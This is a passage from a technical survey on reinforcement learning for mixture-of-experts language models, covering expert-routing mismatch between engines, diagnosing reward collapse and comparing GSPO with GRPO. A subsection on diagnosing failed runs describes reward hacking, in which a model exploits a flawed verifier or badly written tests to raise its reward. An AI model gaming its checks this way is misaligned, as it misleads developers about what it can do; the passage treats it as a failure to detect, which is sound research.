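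The 94% is more informative when compared with what chance would produce. If every router disagreed with a probability of 10%, independently of the others, the share of tokens with at least one disagreement would be

$$1 - 0.9^{48} = 99.4\%$$

If layers disagreed independently, only 0.6% of tokens would keep their whole route, but 6% did in the measurement. Differences in the disagreement rate between layers can't explain the gap, because with the same average rate and independent layers, even fewer tokens would keep their whole route. Disagreements must therefore cluster in particular tokens. One likely reason is that a swap in an early layer changes the inputs to all later routers. Some tokens may also have near-ties in many layers at once.

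The engine comparison by Yu and colleagues from the previous section shows the same pattern. It covered 6,000 positions from 250 responses, with HuggingFace Transformers as the training engine and vLLM as the inference engine. On average, the two engines selected different experts in 3.69 of the 24 layers of Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B-Chat, or about 15%, and they agreed in every layer at 8.0% of positions. If disagreements at that rate had been independent across layers, the engines would have agreed in every layer at 1.8% of positions.

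Tokens with more disagreements also had larger gaps in probability. The share of log-probabilities that differed by more than 0.5 rose from 4.51% where all layers agreed to 18.48% where seven or more disagreed. Yu and colleagues repeated the analysis without the closest ties, counting only disagreements in which the router's margin at the cutoff was above 0.001. The share then rose from 6.40% at positions with no such disagreement to 30.78% at those with seven or more.

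Even when both engines route a token the same way, they have almost always routed some earlier token in the text differently. Of the tokens that Yu and colleagues examined, only 0.25% had preceding text in which every recorded route matched.

Little is known about which layers' expert selections differ most between engines. *miniTE* (2026), a paper on training with the 4-bit number format NVFP4, reports that expert selections differed between engines and that the divergence rose and fell across layers instead of growing steadily with depth. In a test where a layer used the same experts in both engines but kept the inputs it would naturally receive, the outputs of the experts' first matrix multiplication still differed by 4% to 61% in relative terms, depending on the layer, and those of the second by 8% to 76%. A 4-bit test on four prompts is limited evidence about typical 16-bit runs, but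 it shows that outputs can differ even when the engines choose the same experts.

### Mixture-of-experts and dense models compared

Ma and colleagues ran the same probability comparison on Qwen3-8B, a dense model. The estimated KL was $6.4 \times 10^{-4}$, compared with $1.535 \times 10^{-3}$ for the MoE model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. If every token deviated equally, the probabilities would differ by about 3.6% for the dense model and 5.5% for the MoE model. The gap was wider for extreme tokens, whose fraction at thresholds above 2 was an order of magnitude larger in the MoE model.

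The two models differ in more than routing, so the comparison alone doesn't show that routes cause the excess. Replay experiments are better evidence. When Ma and colleagues made Megatron use SGLang's routes, the KL fell by about half, and *Relax* (2026) reports that log-probability mismatch fell by about 38% on the same model.

Yu and colleagues found a larger contrast with Qwen1.5-14B-Chat as the dense model. Over roughly 12 million sampled tokens per model, the engines' log-odds differed by more than 1 for 0.028% of the dense model's tokens and 1.13% of the MoE model's, about 40 times as many. The largest difference was 2.13 in the dense model and 19.38 in the MoE model.

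MoE models also vary widely among themselves, as further measurements by Ma and colleagues show:

| Model | Experts per layer | Training–inference KL | $F(2)$ | Extreme tokens, about one in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, fine-tuned | 64 | $4.06 \times 10^{-3}$ | $2.25 \times 10^{-3}$ | 440 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | $1.37 \times 10^{-3}$ | $2.54 \times 10^{-4}$ | 3,900 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, fine-tuned | 8 | $1.03 \times 10^{-3}$ | $9.77 \times 10^{-5}$ | 10,200 |
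| Moonlight-16B-A3B-Instruct | 64 | $3.67 \times 10^{-4}$ | $1.73 \times 10^{-5}$ | 58,000 |

DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Moonlight both have 64 experts per layer and use shared experts, yet their extreme-token fractions differ by a factor of 130, so a threshold chosen for one model may be useless for another. Moonlight's KL is lower than that of the dense Qwen3-8B, which shows that an MoE model doesn't always have a larger gap than a dense one. The KL for Qwen3-30B-A3B is about 11% lower here than in the main measurement, which suggests that small differences between two such estimates mean little.

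### Drift after an update

The best-known figure for drift comes from Alibaba's Qwen team. In their GSPO paper, Zheng and colleagues report that after each gradient update to Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, roughly 10% of the experts activated for the same response differ from those activated under the old policy. They add that the problem becomes prominent in deeper models.

This 10% is the share of experts that change after an update, whereas the 10% of Ma and colleagues is the share of routers that differ between engines. Each token in this model involves 384 expert selections, so 10% would be about 38 changed selections per token. If these were spread evenly and independently, about 57% of routers would have at least one different expert. If the figure does refer to experts, a single update would change several times as many selections as the switch from SGLang to Megatron. If "experts" was a loose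 term for routers, the two effects would be about equally large.

The paper doesn't settle the question because it doesn't describe how the measurement was made. It omits the number of responses, the learning rate, and whether both sets of routes came from the training engine. Zhang and colleagues also mention about 10%, but they attribute it to prior studies, so it isn't independent confirmation.

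The figure covers only one update. Later updates on the same batch can replace further experts or restore earlier ones, so multiplying the figure by the number of updates would not give the total drift. Recording the routes again before each mini-batch would show how drift accumulates.

### The noise floor

Routes can also change when the same engine runs twice with the same weights. Ma and colleagues explain that an inference engine's batch size varies as requests arrive and finish, which can make the software choose different kernels. A near-tie between experts may then resolve differently.

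An experimenter can measure this noise floor by running each engine twice over the same finished responses, batched differently each time, and counting the route changes between the two passes. The equivalent control for drift is an update with a learning rate of zero. The routing analyses by Ma and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues include no such floor, so it is unclear how much of the mismatch they report comes from differences between the engines. If two passes of SGLang disagreed in, say, 8% of routers, giving Megatron the same kernels would do little to reduce the mismatch unless those kernels also returned the same results for every batch size.

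How an engine processes the text may also affect the mismatch. Yu and colleagues cut each response at the sampled position and had vLLM process all the preceding text afresh before generating one token, rather than recording routes during normal token-by-token generation. Comparing routes from normal generation with those from a fresh pass in the same engine would show whether this difference adds to the mismatch.

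The sample size needed depends on the measure. A few thousand positions from many different responses are enough to estimate a router share near 10%. But at the rate Ma and colleagues measured for Qwen3-30B-A3B, 6,000 positions would contain only one or two tokens that count as extreme at $\tau = 2$, so estimating $F(2)$ takes millions of tokens.

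## Finding the cause of a reward collapse

Changes in expert routing, stale data, rounding differences outside the router and a faulty verifier can all make reward fall during training, and they can produce similar curves. The surest way to tell them apart is to remove one suspected cause, keep everything else the same, and see whether the reward still falls.

### What the published collapses looked like

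Jin and colleagues give the fullest description of a reward collapse, from an asynchronous run that trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with plain GRPO. Reward rose early on, dropped sharply after about 100 steps and eventually turned negative. A correct answer earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so a negative average means more than half the answers were wrong. Over the same period, responses shrank from about 6,000 tokens to about 2,000, the training–inference KL grew beyond the plotted range, and the gradient norm rose sharply.

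Ma and colleagues report collapses in nine synchronous runs without rollout replay, which makes the training engine use the routes recorded by the rollout engine. Eight of the nine runs trained on math problems.

| Starting model | Method | Updates per batch | Best benchmark score at step | Collapse at step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | GRPO | 1 | 100 | 105 |
| Same, router weights frozen | GRPO | 1 | 115 | 120 |
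| Base model fine-tuned on instructions | GRPO | 1 | 55 | 60 |
| Same | GRPO | 8 | 100 | 120 |
| Same | GRPO with TIS | 1 | 90 | 105 |
| Base model fine-tuned on long reasoning | GRPO | 1 | 25 | 40 |
| Same | GSPO | 4 | 55 | 90 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, software engineering | GRPO | 1 | 70 | 90 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite fine-tuned on long reasoning | GRPO | 1 | 55 | 100 |

Truncated importance sampling (TIS) weights each token by the ratio of its training probability to its rollout probability, capped at a maximum (here 2). GSPO uses one ratio for the whole response.

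In three of these runs, the benchmark score peaked five steps before the collapse. Ma and colleagues tested the math models every five steps, so the peak came only one test earlier. At about eight minutes per step, that leaves about 40 minutes to notice a problem.

The probability gap between the engines might give earlier warning, but the published curves don't show how much earlier. In the instruction-tuned run with one update per batch, $F(2)$, the share of tokens whose two probabilities differ by more than a factor of two, passed 0.1 after 60 steps. This is about 400 times the share Ma and colleagues measured for the released Qwen3-30B-A3B. But they also date this run's collapse to step 60, so $F(2)$ may have reached that level only as the model was failing. They observed that KL and $F(2)$ increased over the course of training, so a slow rise is weak evidence of trouble. Collapsed runs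 almost always had abnormally high values, but the paper gives no threshold that predicts a collapse.

A run can partly recover from a collapse. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with GRPO and two updates per batch. The validation score fell sharply between about steps 200 and 500, then partly recovered. It remained volatile, and the trained model averaged 71.5 on five math benchmarks, down from 74.2 before training. They attribute the instability to route changes that make the token ratios fluctuate and frequently trigger clipping. The reward also collapsed when they used GRPO to train a much smaller model, which has 385 million parameters and routes each token to one of eight experts.

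Zheng and colleagues report a worse outcome in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, where collapse under GRPO was often irreversible. Returning to an earlier checkpoint didn't help, even when they also retuned the clipping range, allowed longer responses or changed the prompts. The earlier checkpoint may already have been damaged, or the original cause may have produced a second collapse. They don't list turning replay on among the repairs they tried, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

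The handbook *What Broke & Why* describes the signs of collapse on a training dashboard: the largest token ratios grow extreme, the share of tokens clipped at the upper bound climbs toward 1, and the gradient becomes undefined, usually in under 50 steps. Eight of the nine collapses in the table came after step 50, so a run that gets that far may still collapse. The clipped share needs a baseline from the same algorithm, because Zheng and colleagues found that a stable GSPO run clipped about 100 times as many tokens as GRPO.

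Logging clipping separately for positive and negative advantages makes these signs easier to read, because an expert swap removes a token from the update for only one sign of the advantage. Logging reward before filtering the prompts also helps. Ma and colleagues keep only groups in which some but not all responses are correct, so with eight responses per group, the average accuracy of the kept groups must lie between 12.5% and 87.5%, even if the model fails nearly every prompt.

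### Overloaded experts

Routing can also fail without any loss of reward. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on a model family of up to 1.02 trillion parameters, compares two runs of its largest model that differed only in whether training could change the router weights. With trainable routers, tokens became concentrated on fewer experts. In one layer with 384 experts, the load on the busiest expert rose from 6 to 16 times the average within 20 steps. The share of experts receiving less than a tenth of the average load rose from 0.5% to 22%.

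The developers then restored the original router weights in the checkpoint from step 20, leaving all other weights as they were. The load returned almost to its initial balance, and the benchmark scores didn't change. The updated router weights had therefore caused the crowding, which hadn't yet hurt the model's answers. For the main run, the developers froze the routers.

The same swap can help find the cause of a reward collapse. If putting the old router weights back into a collapsed model restored its scores, the damage would be in the routers. If the scores stayed low, the damage would be mainly in the other weights, or in the fit between them and the old routers.

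A collapse does not require changes in the router weights. In one run in the table above, Ma and colleagues froze the routers from the start, and the model still collapsed at around step 120, compared with step 105 when the routers could learn. With one run of each kind, the 15-step difference could be chance. Route changes remain a possible cause, because routes can still change when frozen routers receive changing inputs and the two engines round differently.

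Uneven routing can also stop a run. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that one group of GPUs ran out of memory after receiving over 30 times the average number of tokens in a single layer, although the load over the full batch was fairly even. This kind of interruption is unrelated to the quality of the policy.

### How reward hacking differs

In reward hacking, the model learns to exploit a flaw in the verifier, so the training reward rises while answer quality stagnates or falls. Suppose a math verifier accepts any response that contains the correct number. A model could learn to list many numbers, and its training accuracy might rise from 50% to 80% while its accuracy under a stricter verifier fell from 50% to 40%. In a collapse, accuracy would fall under both verifiers.

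Reward hacking and collapse may also differ in gradient norm. As the exploit spreads, the verifier accepts every response in more of the groups. Under GRPO's advantage formula, those groups contribute no gradient, so the gradient norm tends to shrink. It grew in the collapses described by Jin and colleagues and by Ma and colleagues. The KL may also fall during reward hacking, because a model that repeats the same trick becomes more certain of its tokens. Both effects help distinguish reward hacking from collapse, but genuine learning produces them too.

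Tests outside the training set-up are better evidence of progress. *MiMo-V2.6* trained its coding agents with four harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools, and tested them with three others. The average success rate on the unfamiliar harnesses rose from about 50% to 66%, so the model probably hadn't just learned the quirks of the training harnesses. It could still have learned a trick that works in every harness, such as exploiting a badly written test.

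The following table compares the signs to expect. "Other off-policy trouble" covers stale data and engine differences that don't involve routes.

| Sign | Routing trouble | Other off-policy trouble | Reward hacking | Which causes share the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | Falls | Falls | Rises or stays high | Routing and other off-policy |
| Independently verified score | Falls | Falls | Stalls or falls | All three |
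| Response length | May fall sharply | May fall sharply | May rise or fall | All three |
| Gradient norm | Rises, often in spikes | Rises, often in spikes | Steady or shrinking | Routing and other off-policy |
| Clipped share of tokens | Rises in bursts if routes change between updates | Rises if data are stale | No direct effect | Routing and other off-policy |
| KL and $F(2)$ under equal weights | Rise if engines choose different routes | Rise if engines differ in other ways | No direct effect | Routing and other off-policy |
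| KL and $F(2)$ after replaying recorded routes | Fall sharply | Change little | Change little | Other off-policy and hacking |

Most signs do not distinguish routing problems from other off-policy problems. Only the sign in the last row does so directly, and checking it requires an experiment. The causes can also occur together, for instance when a model first learns to exploit the verifier and later collapses.

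### Checking the reward

The easiest test is to take saved responses from before and after the reward collapsed and score them with an independent verifier, such as a stricter program or a person who knows the subject. With 200 responses from each point and an accuracy near 50%, each estimate has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large change.

If the training reward and the independent score have both fallen, the answers have become worse. If the training reward has risen while the independent score has fallen, reward hacking is the likely explanation. If only the training reward has fallen, the problem is probably in the scoring. The model may have started to write correct answers in a format that the training verifier can't parse, or longer responses may be hitting the token limit before they reach an answer.

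Infrastructure failures can also lower the reward. Xiaomi's developers had to restart the larger MiMo run after the grading system became unreachable over the network. If software counted missing grades as wrong answers, reward would fall within a single step, probably without a matching change in KL or response length. *MiMo-V2.6* describes rules that detect infrastructure failures and keep the affected data out of the training signal.

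### Rescoring one batch

After confirming that quality has fallen, the experimenter measures how much of the gap between the engines comes from differences in routing. This requires a batch of responses, the routes recorded in the rollout engine, and the model weights that generated the responses. The training engine processes the batch twice, first with its own routes and then with the recorded ones, and the experimenter compares the KL and $F(2)$ from the two passes.

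Ma and colleagues did this for four models, and their results provide reference values:

| Model | Fall in KL with recorded routes | $F(2)$ with own routes | $F(2)$ with recorded routes | $F(2)$ smaller by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 49% | $2.54 \times 10^{-4}$ | $5.83 \times 10^{-6}$ | 44 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, fine-tuned | 71% | $2.25 \times 10^{-3}$ | $2.16 \times 10^{-4}$ | 10 |
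| Mixtral-8x7B, fine-tuned | 52% | $9.77 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1.08 \times 10^{-6}$ | 90 |
| Moonlight-16B-A3B-Instruct | 48% | $1.73 \times 10^{-5}$ | $6.94 \times 10^{-7}$ | 25 |

Replay removes most of the extreme differences but leaves up to half of the KL, so many small differences must have other sources. The relative change is more informative than the absolute level, because even with replay, DeepSeek-V2-Lite has nearly as many extreme tokens as Qwen3-30B-A3B has without it.

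If the recorded routes make little difference, the gap must have another cause, possibly the sampling method. Under top-$p$ sampling, the rollout engine samples only from the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of $p$. With $p = 0.95$, this raises the probability of each remaining token by up to 5%. The error is always in the same direction, so it accumulates over a long response. A training engine that uses the full vocabulary will compute different probabilities from the rollout engine even if both use the same experts. *MiMo-V2.6* therefore replays the set of candidate tokens as well as the routes.

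If the gap is small in both passes, engine mismatch is an unlikely cause, and staleness becomes the main candidate. A similar comparison can measure how much routing drift contributes. After an update, the training engine scores the batch once with its current routes and once with the routes it chose under the old weights.

The gap may differ between step 5 and step 100, so the test is more useful when run on both an early batch and one from shortly before the collapse.

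### Restarting before the collapse

Rescoring measures the size of routing's effect, but not whether it damages training. To test this, the experimenter can restart from a checkpoint before the collapse with rollout replay turned on. A second run from the same checkpoint, with the same prompts and the original settings, is an essential control, because restarting changes the random sampling and might avoid the collapse by itself. A third run with TIS and no replay shows whether correcting the token weights is enough.

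| Unchanged run | Replay run | TIS run | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapses | Stable | Collapses | Route differences do damage that capped token weights don't repair |
| Collapses | Stable | Stable | The probability gap does the damage, and routes are a major source of it |
| Collapses | Collapses | Stable | Most of the harmful gap comes from sources other than routes |
| Collapses | Collapses | Collapses | The checkpoint is already damaged, or the cause lies elsewhere |
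| Stable | Any result | Any result | The first collapse depended partly on chance, so the test needs repeating |

At eight minutes per step, a 40-step run takes a little over five hours. The checkpoint should come from well before the first abnormal readings, because Zheng and colleagues found that returning to an earlier checkpoint often failed. If all three runs collapse, repeating the test from a still earlier checkpoint can show whether the damage happened before the first checkpoint was saved.

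Published advice conflicts on whether replay helps. *What Broke & Why* says that replay does not fix exploding ratios, but it doesn't specify which form of replay it means. Zheng and colleagues found that GRPO needed replay to converge normally on an MoE model. The form matters because reusing the training engine's routes does not remove the mismatch with the rollout engine. A team can use the restart test to find out whether replay helps its own model.

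### Removing staleness

Making only one update per batch removes routing drift from the ratio. If the collapse then disappears, staleness contributed to it. If it remains, drift within the batch can't be the cause, but routing mismatch between engines still could be. Seven of the nine collapses that Ma and colleagues report happened with one update per batch.

Ma and colleagues' results do not establish that staleness delays collapse, because their runs differed in more than the number of updates per batch. The instruction-tuned model collapsed at step 60 with one update per batch and at step 120 with eight. However, the learning rate was $3 \times 10^{-6}$ for single updates and $1 \times 10^{-6}$ for multiple updates, and each single update averaged over eight times as many responses. The run with eight updates also learned less, with a best average score of 48.8 compared with 62.2 for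 the single-update run.

Jin and colleagues kept the learning rate constant in their synchronous runs. With plain GRPO, the best accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition math problems, was 77.7% with one update per batch, 62.2% with four and 53.4% with sixteen. The scores on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, showed no such trend, at 61.2%, 46.3% and 61.1%. The number of updates rose along with the staleness, so the weights could move further between rollouts.

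A cleaner test keeps the size and number of updates fixed and changes only the age of the data. The system would sample 256 fresh responses before every update instead of sampling 2,048 and splitting them into eight mini-batches. Training would be slower because the rollout engine would need new weights eight times as often, but researchers could attribute a difference in stability to staleness.

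Lowering the learning rate is a simpler check. *What Broke & Why* recommends a rate 2 to 10 times lower for MoE models than for dense ones. With a lower rate, each update changes the routing less, but the mismatch between engines isn't directly reduced. A lower rate also slows all learning, so it may only delay a collapse. The comparison should therefore continue until the slower run reaches the reward at which the original run collapsed.

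### Making the engines agree

If the training and inference engines computed identical router logits and broke ties by the same rule, they would select the same experts, and routing mismatch would disappear without replay. Jin and colleagues describe three lines of work toward identical computation. Some researchers have studied how the order of additions and the composition of a batch change results. Others have built kernels that return the same bits however many GPUs share a calculation, and a third group has aligned whole training and inference programs bit for bit.

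The most decisive test is to train with engines that agree exactly and only one update per batch. The policy that generated the data is then the policy being trained, so the engine term and the staleness term are both 1, and the routes match. If reward still collapses, something else must be the cause, such as the verifier, the learning rate or the optimiser.

Jin and colleagues point out that numerical alignment can't correct for several updates per batch or for asynchronous training, because the weights themselves then differ. It also rules out using different number formats in the two engines, which they did in their own experiments.

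Raising precision is easier than exact alignment, but the interpretation of the result depends on where precision is raised. Ma and colleagues mention earlier work that computed the model's output layer in 32 bits to reduce the mismatch. The output layer comes after all the routers, so this change can't affect the routes for a given text. If it prevents the collapse, the harmful part of the mismatch probably arose outside the routers.

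One proposed fix is to use fp16 instead of bf16. Both formats have 16 bits, but fp16 rounds about eight times as finely and covers a much smaller range of values. Finer rounding should make near-ties between experts flip less often, but it also reduces every other rounding error. If switching to fp16 helps, that would therefore suggest a numerical mismatch, but not necessarily one in routing. Rescoring a batch with recorded routes, before and after the switch, would show how much of the improvement came from routing.

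### Cause or symptom

The KL between the engines can rise before a collapse that their disagreement didn't cause. A model that is already degenerating may become less certain of its tokens, which raises the KL even if the engines' log-odds differ by no more than before. Suppose the log-odds always differ by 0.3. A token with a probability of 0.99 then adds almost nothing to the KL, while one with a probability of 0.50 adds about 0.01. If the share of tokens at 0.50 rose from 10% to 50%, the KL would rise from about 0.001 to about 0.006.

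A rise in $F(2)$ is harder to attribute to growing uncertainty alone. The logarithm of a probability never changes by more than its log-odds do, so a ratio above 2 requires a log-odds difference of at least $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. When $F(2)$ passed 0.1 in the run by Ma and colleagues, at least 10% of tokens must have had such a difference. Growing uncertainty could have made large differences more visible, but it couldn't have pushed the ratio past 2 for tokens with smaller differences. The model may still have begun to write unusual text on which the engines' probabilities differ more, in which case the larger gap would be a symptom rather than a cause.

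Scoring fixed text can show whether the log-odds gap between the engines grows because the weights changed or because the responses did. The experimenter saves responses from the start of training and has both engines score them with the weights of each later checkpoint. If the gap grows on these old responses, the weights have changed in a way that makes the engines disagree more. If it grows only on newly generated responses, the cause is the change in the text. Frequent checkpoints would also show whether the gap widened before the independently verified score began to fall.

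Experiments that intervene in training are stronger evidence of cause than the order of events. When Ma and colleagues repeated runs with rollout replay, the runs did not collapse, which supports a causal role for routing. However, replay also changes which experts receive gradients, so its success can't be credited to the smaller probability gap alone.

TIS leaves the training engine's routes in place. In Jin and colleagues' asynchronous experiment, it kept the reward positive and the KL and gradient norm low. It kept Ma and colleagues' base model stable for all 180 steps, but only delayed the collapse of their instruction-tuned model from step 60 to step 105. Differing routes therefore don't make collapse inevitable if the token weights account for the resulting gap, but capped weights aren't always enough.

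In the same asynchronous experiment, rollout replay prevented the reward collapse, but KL and gradient norm still rose late in training and validation accuracy declined. Something besides expert selection must have contributed, most likely the older weights used to generate the data or the 8-bit rollouts. These results suggest that route changes and other errors both widen a probability gap, and that training becomes unstable when the gap isn't corrected. The evidence comes from individual runs, mostly on Qwen3-30B-A3B and its fine-tuned variants.

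## Using one ratio for the whole response

If route changes make token ratios volatile, one remedy is to weight every token in a response by the same ratio. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which Zheng and colleagues introduced in July 2025, does this by computing a single ratio for each response and clipping it. It doesn't change the router or the routes.

### From token ratios to a sequence ratio

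Zheng and colleagues argue that the correction for staleness should apply to the same unit as the reward, which the verifier gives to the whole response. GSPO therefore starts from the importance-sampling weight of the response, the product of its token ratios, and takes the $T_i$-th root, where $T_i$ is the number of tokens:

$$s_i = \big(r_{i,1}\, r_{i,2} \cdots r_{i,T_i}\big)^{1/T_i} = \exp\left(\frac{\log r_{i,1} + \dots + \log r_{i,T_i}}{T_i}\right)$$

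The result is the geometric mean of the token ratios. Without the root, ten tokens with a ratio of 3 would multiply a response's weight by $3^{10}$, or 59,049, even if all the other ratios were 1. The product also tends to move further from 1 as responses get longer, so short and long responses would need different clipping ranges. The root puts responses of all lengths on the same per-token scale.

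Taking the root also makes GSPO's weight inexact, because only the product is the exact importance weight. In the earlier case of 1,000 tokens at a ratio of 1.001, GSPO's weight is 1.001, no closer to the exact 2.72 than GRPO's. GSPO is therefore an approximation, as GRPO is, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GSPO as theoretically correct for off-policy importance sampling and only GRPO as an approximation. Any advantage GSPO has over GRPO must come from how it treats outliers and from its clipping.

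GSPO clips the sequence ratio in the way GRPO clips token ratios. With $\bar{s}_i$ for the ratio limited to the range from $1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ to $1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$, the objective is

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{GSPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(s_i\hat{A}_i,\ \bar{s}_i\hat{A}_i\big)\right]$$

When the sequence ratio of a correct response rises above the upper bound, the whole response stops contributing a gradient. The same happens to a wrong response whose ratio falls below the lower bound.

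To find the gradient, note that $\nabla s_i = s_i \nabla \log s_i$, and that $\log s_i$ is an average of log ratios in which only the current policy depends on $\theta$. Leaving clipping aside, one response contributes the following under each method:

$$\text{GRPO:}\quad \frac{\hat{A}_i}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} r_{i,t}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid c_{i,t})$$

$$\text{GSPO:}\quad \frac{\hat{A}_i}{T_i}\,s_i\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid c_{i,t})$$

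GSPO differs from GRPO only in applying one ratio to the whole response instead of a separate ratio to each token. Under GRPO, the earlier token with a ratio of 17 in a wrong response far outweighs its neighbours. Under GSPO, if the response has 1,000 tokens and the other ratios are 1, every token has a weight of 1.003.

Zheng and colleagues also define a variant, GSPO-token, for tasks in which the developer wants to give different tokens different advantages, such as multi-turn conversations. It still weights every token in a response by the same sequence ratio. If all the tokens in a response have the same advantage, GSPO-token has the same gradient as GSPO.

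### A worked example with 1,000 tokens

Zheng and colleagues set GSPO's bounds at 0.9997 and 1.0004, compared with 0.8 and 1.27 for GRPO. Suppose that in a response of 1,000 tokens, ten have a ratio of 3 and the rest a ratio of 1. The sequence ratio is

$$s = 3^{10/1000} = 1.011$$

This is well above 1.0004, so if the response is correct, GSPO drops all 1,000 tokens. GRPO drops only the ten with a ratio of 3. If another ten tokens have a ratio of 1/3, the two groups cancel, the sequence ratio is exactly 1, and GSPO trains on the whole response as if no token's probability had changed.

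| Unusual ratios | Response | GRPO | GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten of 3 | Correct | Drops ten tokens, weights 990 by 1 | Drops all 1,000 tokens |
| Ten of 3 | Wrong | Weights ten tokens by 3, 990 by 1 | Weights all 1,000 by 1.011 |
| Ten of 3, ten of 1/3 | Correct | Drops ten, weights ten by 1/3, 980 by 1 | Weights all 1,000 by 1 |
| Ten of 3, ten of 1/3 | Wrong | Drops ten, weights ten by 3, 980 by 1 | Weights all 1,000 by 1 |

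Under GSPO's upper bound, the log ratios in a response of 1,000 tokens may add up to no more than 0.4, so a single token with a ratio of 1.5 exceeds the limit if the others stay at 1. The limit on the sum grows with length, reaching 12 for a response of 30,000 tokens, which allows the response's likelihood to rise by a factor of about 160,000. GRPO's clipping places almost no limit on the response as a whole, since 1,000 tokens at the permitted ratio of 1.27 would raise its likelihood by a factor of more than $10^{100}$.

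### The experiments of July 2025

Zheng and colleagues compared the two methods on a model fine-tuned from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, with four mini-batches per round of generation. They say they tuned GRPO's clipping range carefully to make the comparison fair. They tracked the training reward and three benchmarks: AIME 2024, with 32 answers per problem; LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, with eight answers per problem; and an Elo rating on CodeForces programming contests.

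GRPO did not converge normally without recompute replay (R2), which stores the experts that the old policy selected in the training engine and reuses them when computing the current policy's probabilities. GSPO trained stably without replay. With the same computation and number of prompts, it also reached higher training reward and benchmark scores than GRPO. GSPO continued to improve as the Qwen team added computation, refreshed the prompts and allowed longer responses, and the team later used it for the Qwen3 models released at the time.

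The most surprising result was that GSPO discarded, through clipping, a share of tokens roughly 100 times larger than GRPO's. Changing the clipping ranges did not remove the difference. Yet GSPO learned faster from the tokens that remained. Zheng and colleagues conclude that GRPO's token-level gradients are noisy and make poor use of the data.

Other explanations are possible. GSPO drops responses whose likelihood has already moved in the intended direction, so training on the discarded tokens may have added little. GRPO may also have been at a disadvantage because it needed replay, which Zheng and colleagues say can limit an MoE model's capacity. The experiment changed the weights, the clipping and the use of replay together, so it can't show which mattered.

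Later comparisons found smaller differences. *Stale but Stable* (2026), a paper on asynchronous training, compared the best AIME 2024 scores of GSPO and GRPO at two levels of staleness. GSPO scored 32.25 and GRPO 31.25 with a lag of 1, and GSPO scored 31.46 and GRPO 30.17 with a lag of 8. The paper notes that this comparison doesn't isolate which kind of mismatch causes later instability.

### Routes still change under GSPO

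GSPO only makes the weighting less sensitive to changes in which experts are selected. Its objective contains no term for the router. The selected experts still change after an update, and the gradient still goes to the experts that the current weights select, which may not be the ones that helped to generate the token. Some accounts of GSPO claim more than its formula supports. For example, *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), a paper on training models to write and answer peer reviews, states that GSPO "fundamentally stabilizes the MoE routing mechanism".

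Zheng and colleagues explain this tolerance by pointing out that an MoE model remains a competent language model when its routes change. Individual token probabilities may jump, but the likelihood of a whole response should not fluctuate drastically. This is plausible for long responses, where upward and downward jumps can offset each other, but the cancellation is incomplete. The tokens in a response are mostly ones the old policy favoured, so a random disturbance lowers their probabilities more often than it raises them. On average, for responses sampled from the old policy,

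$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log r_{i,t}\right] = -D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

where the right-hand side is the divergence between the two next-token distributions. It is never positive. In the earlier toy layer, replacing expert B with C gives an average log ratio of −0.12. Ten such swaps in 1,000 tokens would bring the expected sequence ratio down to about 0.999, which is below GSPO's lower bound of 0.9997. Correct responses would stay in the batch, but many wrong ones would drop out because of routing noise.

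In the GSPO paper, Zheng and colleagues suggest that a system could use the rollout engine's probabilities directly and skip the recompute stage, because sequence likelihoods are less sensitive to differences in precision. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, however, Ma and colleagues measured a training–inference KL of about 0.0015 per token. By the same calculation, the typical sequence ratio would start at about 0.9985, so clipping would remove most wrong responses before the first update. Rollout replay roughly halved this KL, which would still leave the ratio outside the clipping range. Skipping the recompute stage would therefore require a wider range, at least on that pair of engines.

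With the recompute stage in place, GSPO's ratio leaves out the engine term, as GRPO's does. Most of the collapses that Ma and colleagues reported happened with one update per batch. In that setting the two gradients above are identical, so switching from GRPO to GSPO would have changed nothing. Their GSPO run with four updates per batch also collapsed. They also combined GSPO with rollout replay, and the Qwen team itself later returned to token ratios with replay.

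### Credit within a response

*Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (Min, Liu and colleagues, 2026) raises another objection. It argues that only a few tokens may determine whether a solution succeeds, so giving every token in a response the same weight obscures which ones deserve credit.

GRPO doesn't identify which tokens contributed to the answer either. It gives every token in a response the same advantage, and the token ratio measures only how far the token's probability has moved since sampling. A token that introduces an error in a proof may have a ratio of 1, while a harmless choice of wording may have a ratio of 3 because one expert changed. In an MoE model, part of the variation between token weights is therefore routing noise. A developer who has information about individual steps, for example from a verifier that checks each one, can use it in GSPO-token.

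The objection is stronger when it concerns clipping. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that sequence-level clipping removes the gradient from every token in the response, including those that were still informative. In the worked example, ten unusual tokens cause GSPO to discard the gradients from the other 990 as well. GSPO still learned faster in the July 2025 experiments, so discarding them need not be a serious problem. But rollouts are the slowest part of training, and a method that kept the 990 tokens might do better still.

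### Training without the sequence weights

GSPO multiplies the gradient by the sequence ratio and also uses the ratio to decide whether to clip the response. In *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on math problems with and without the multiplier, keeping the same clipping rule. The rollout engine received new weights after every eight updates, and the clipping bounds were 0.9994 and 1.0008, twice as far from 1 as those in the GSPO paper. The learning curves of the two versions mostly overlapped.

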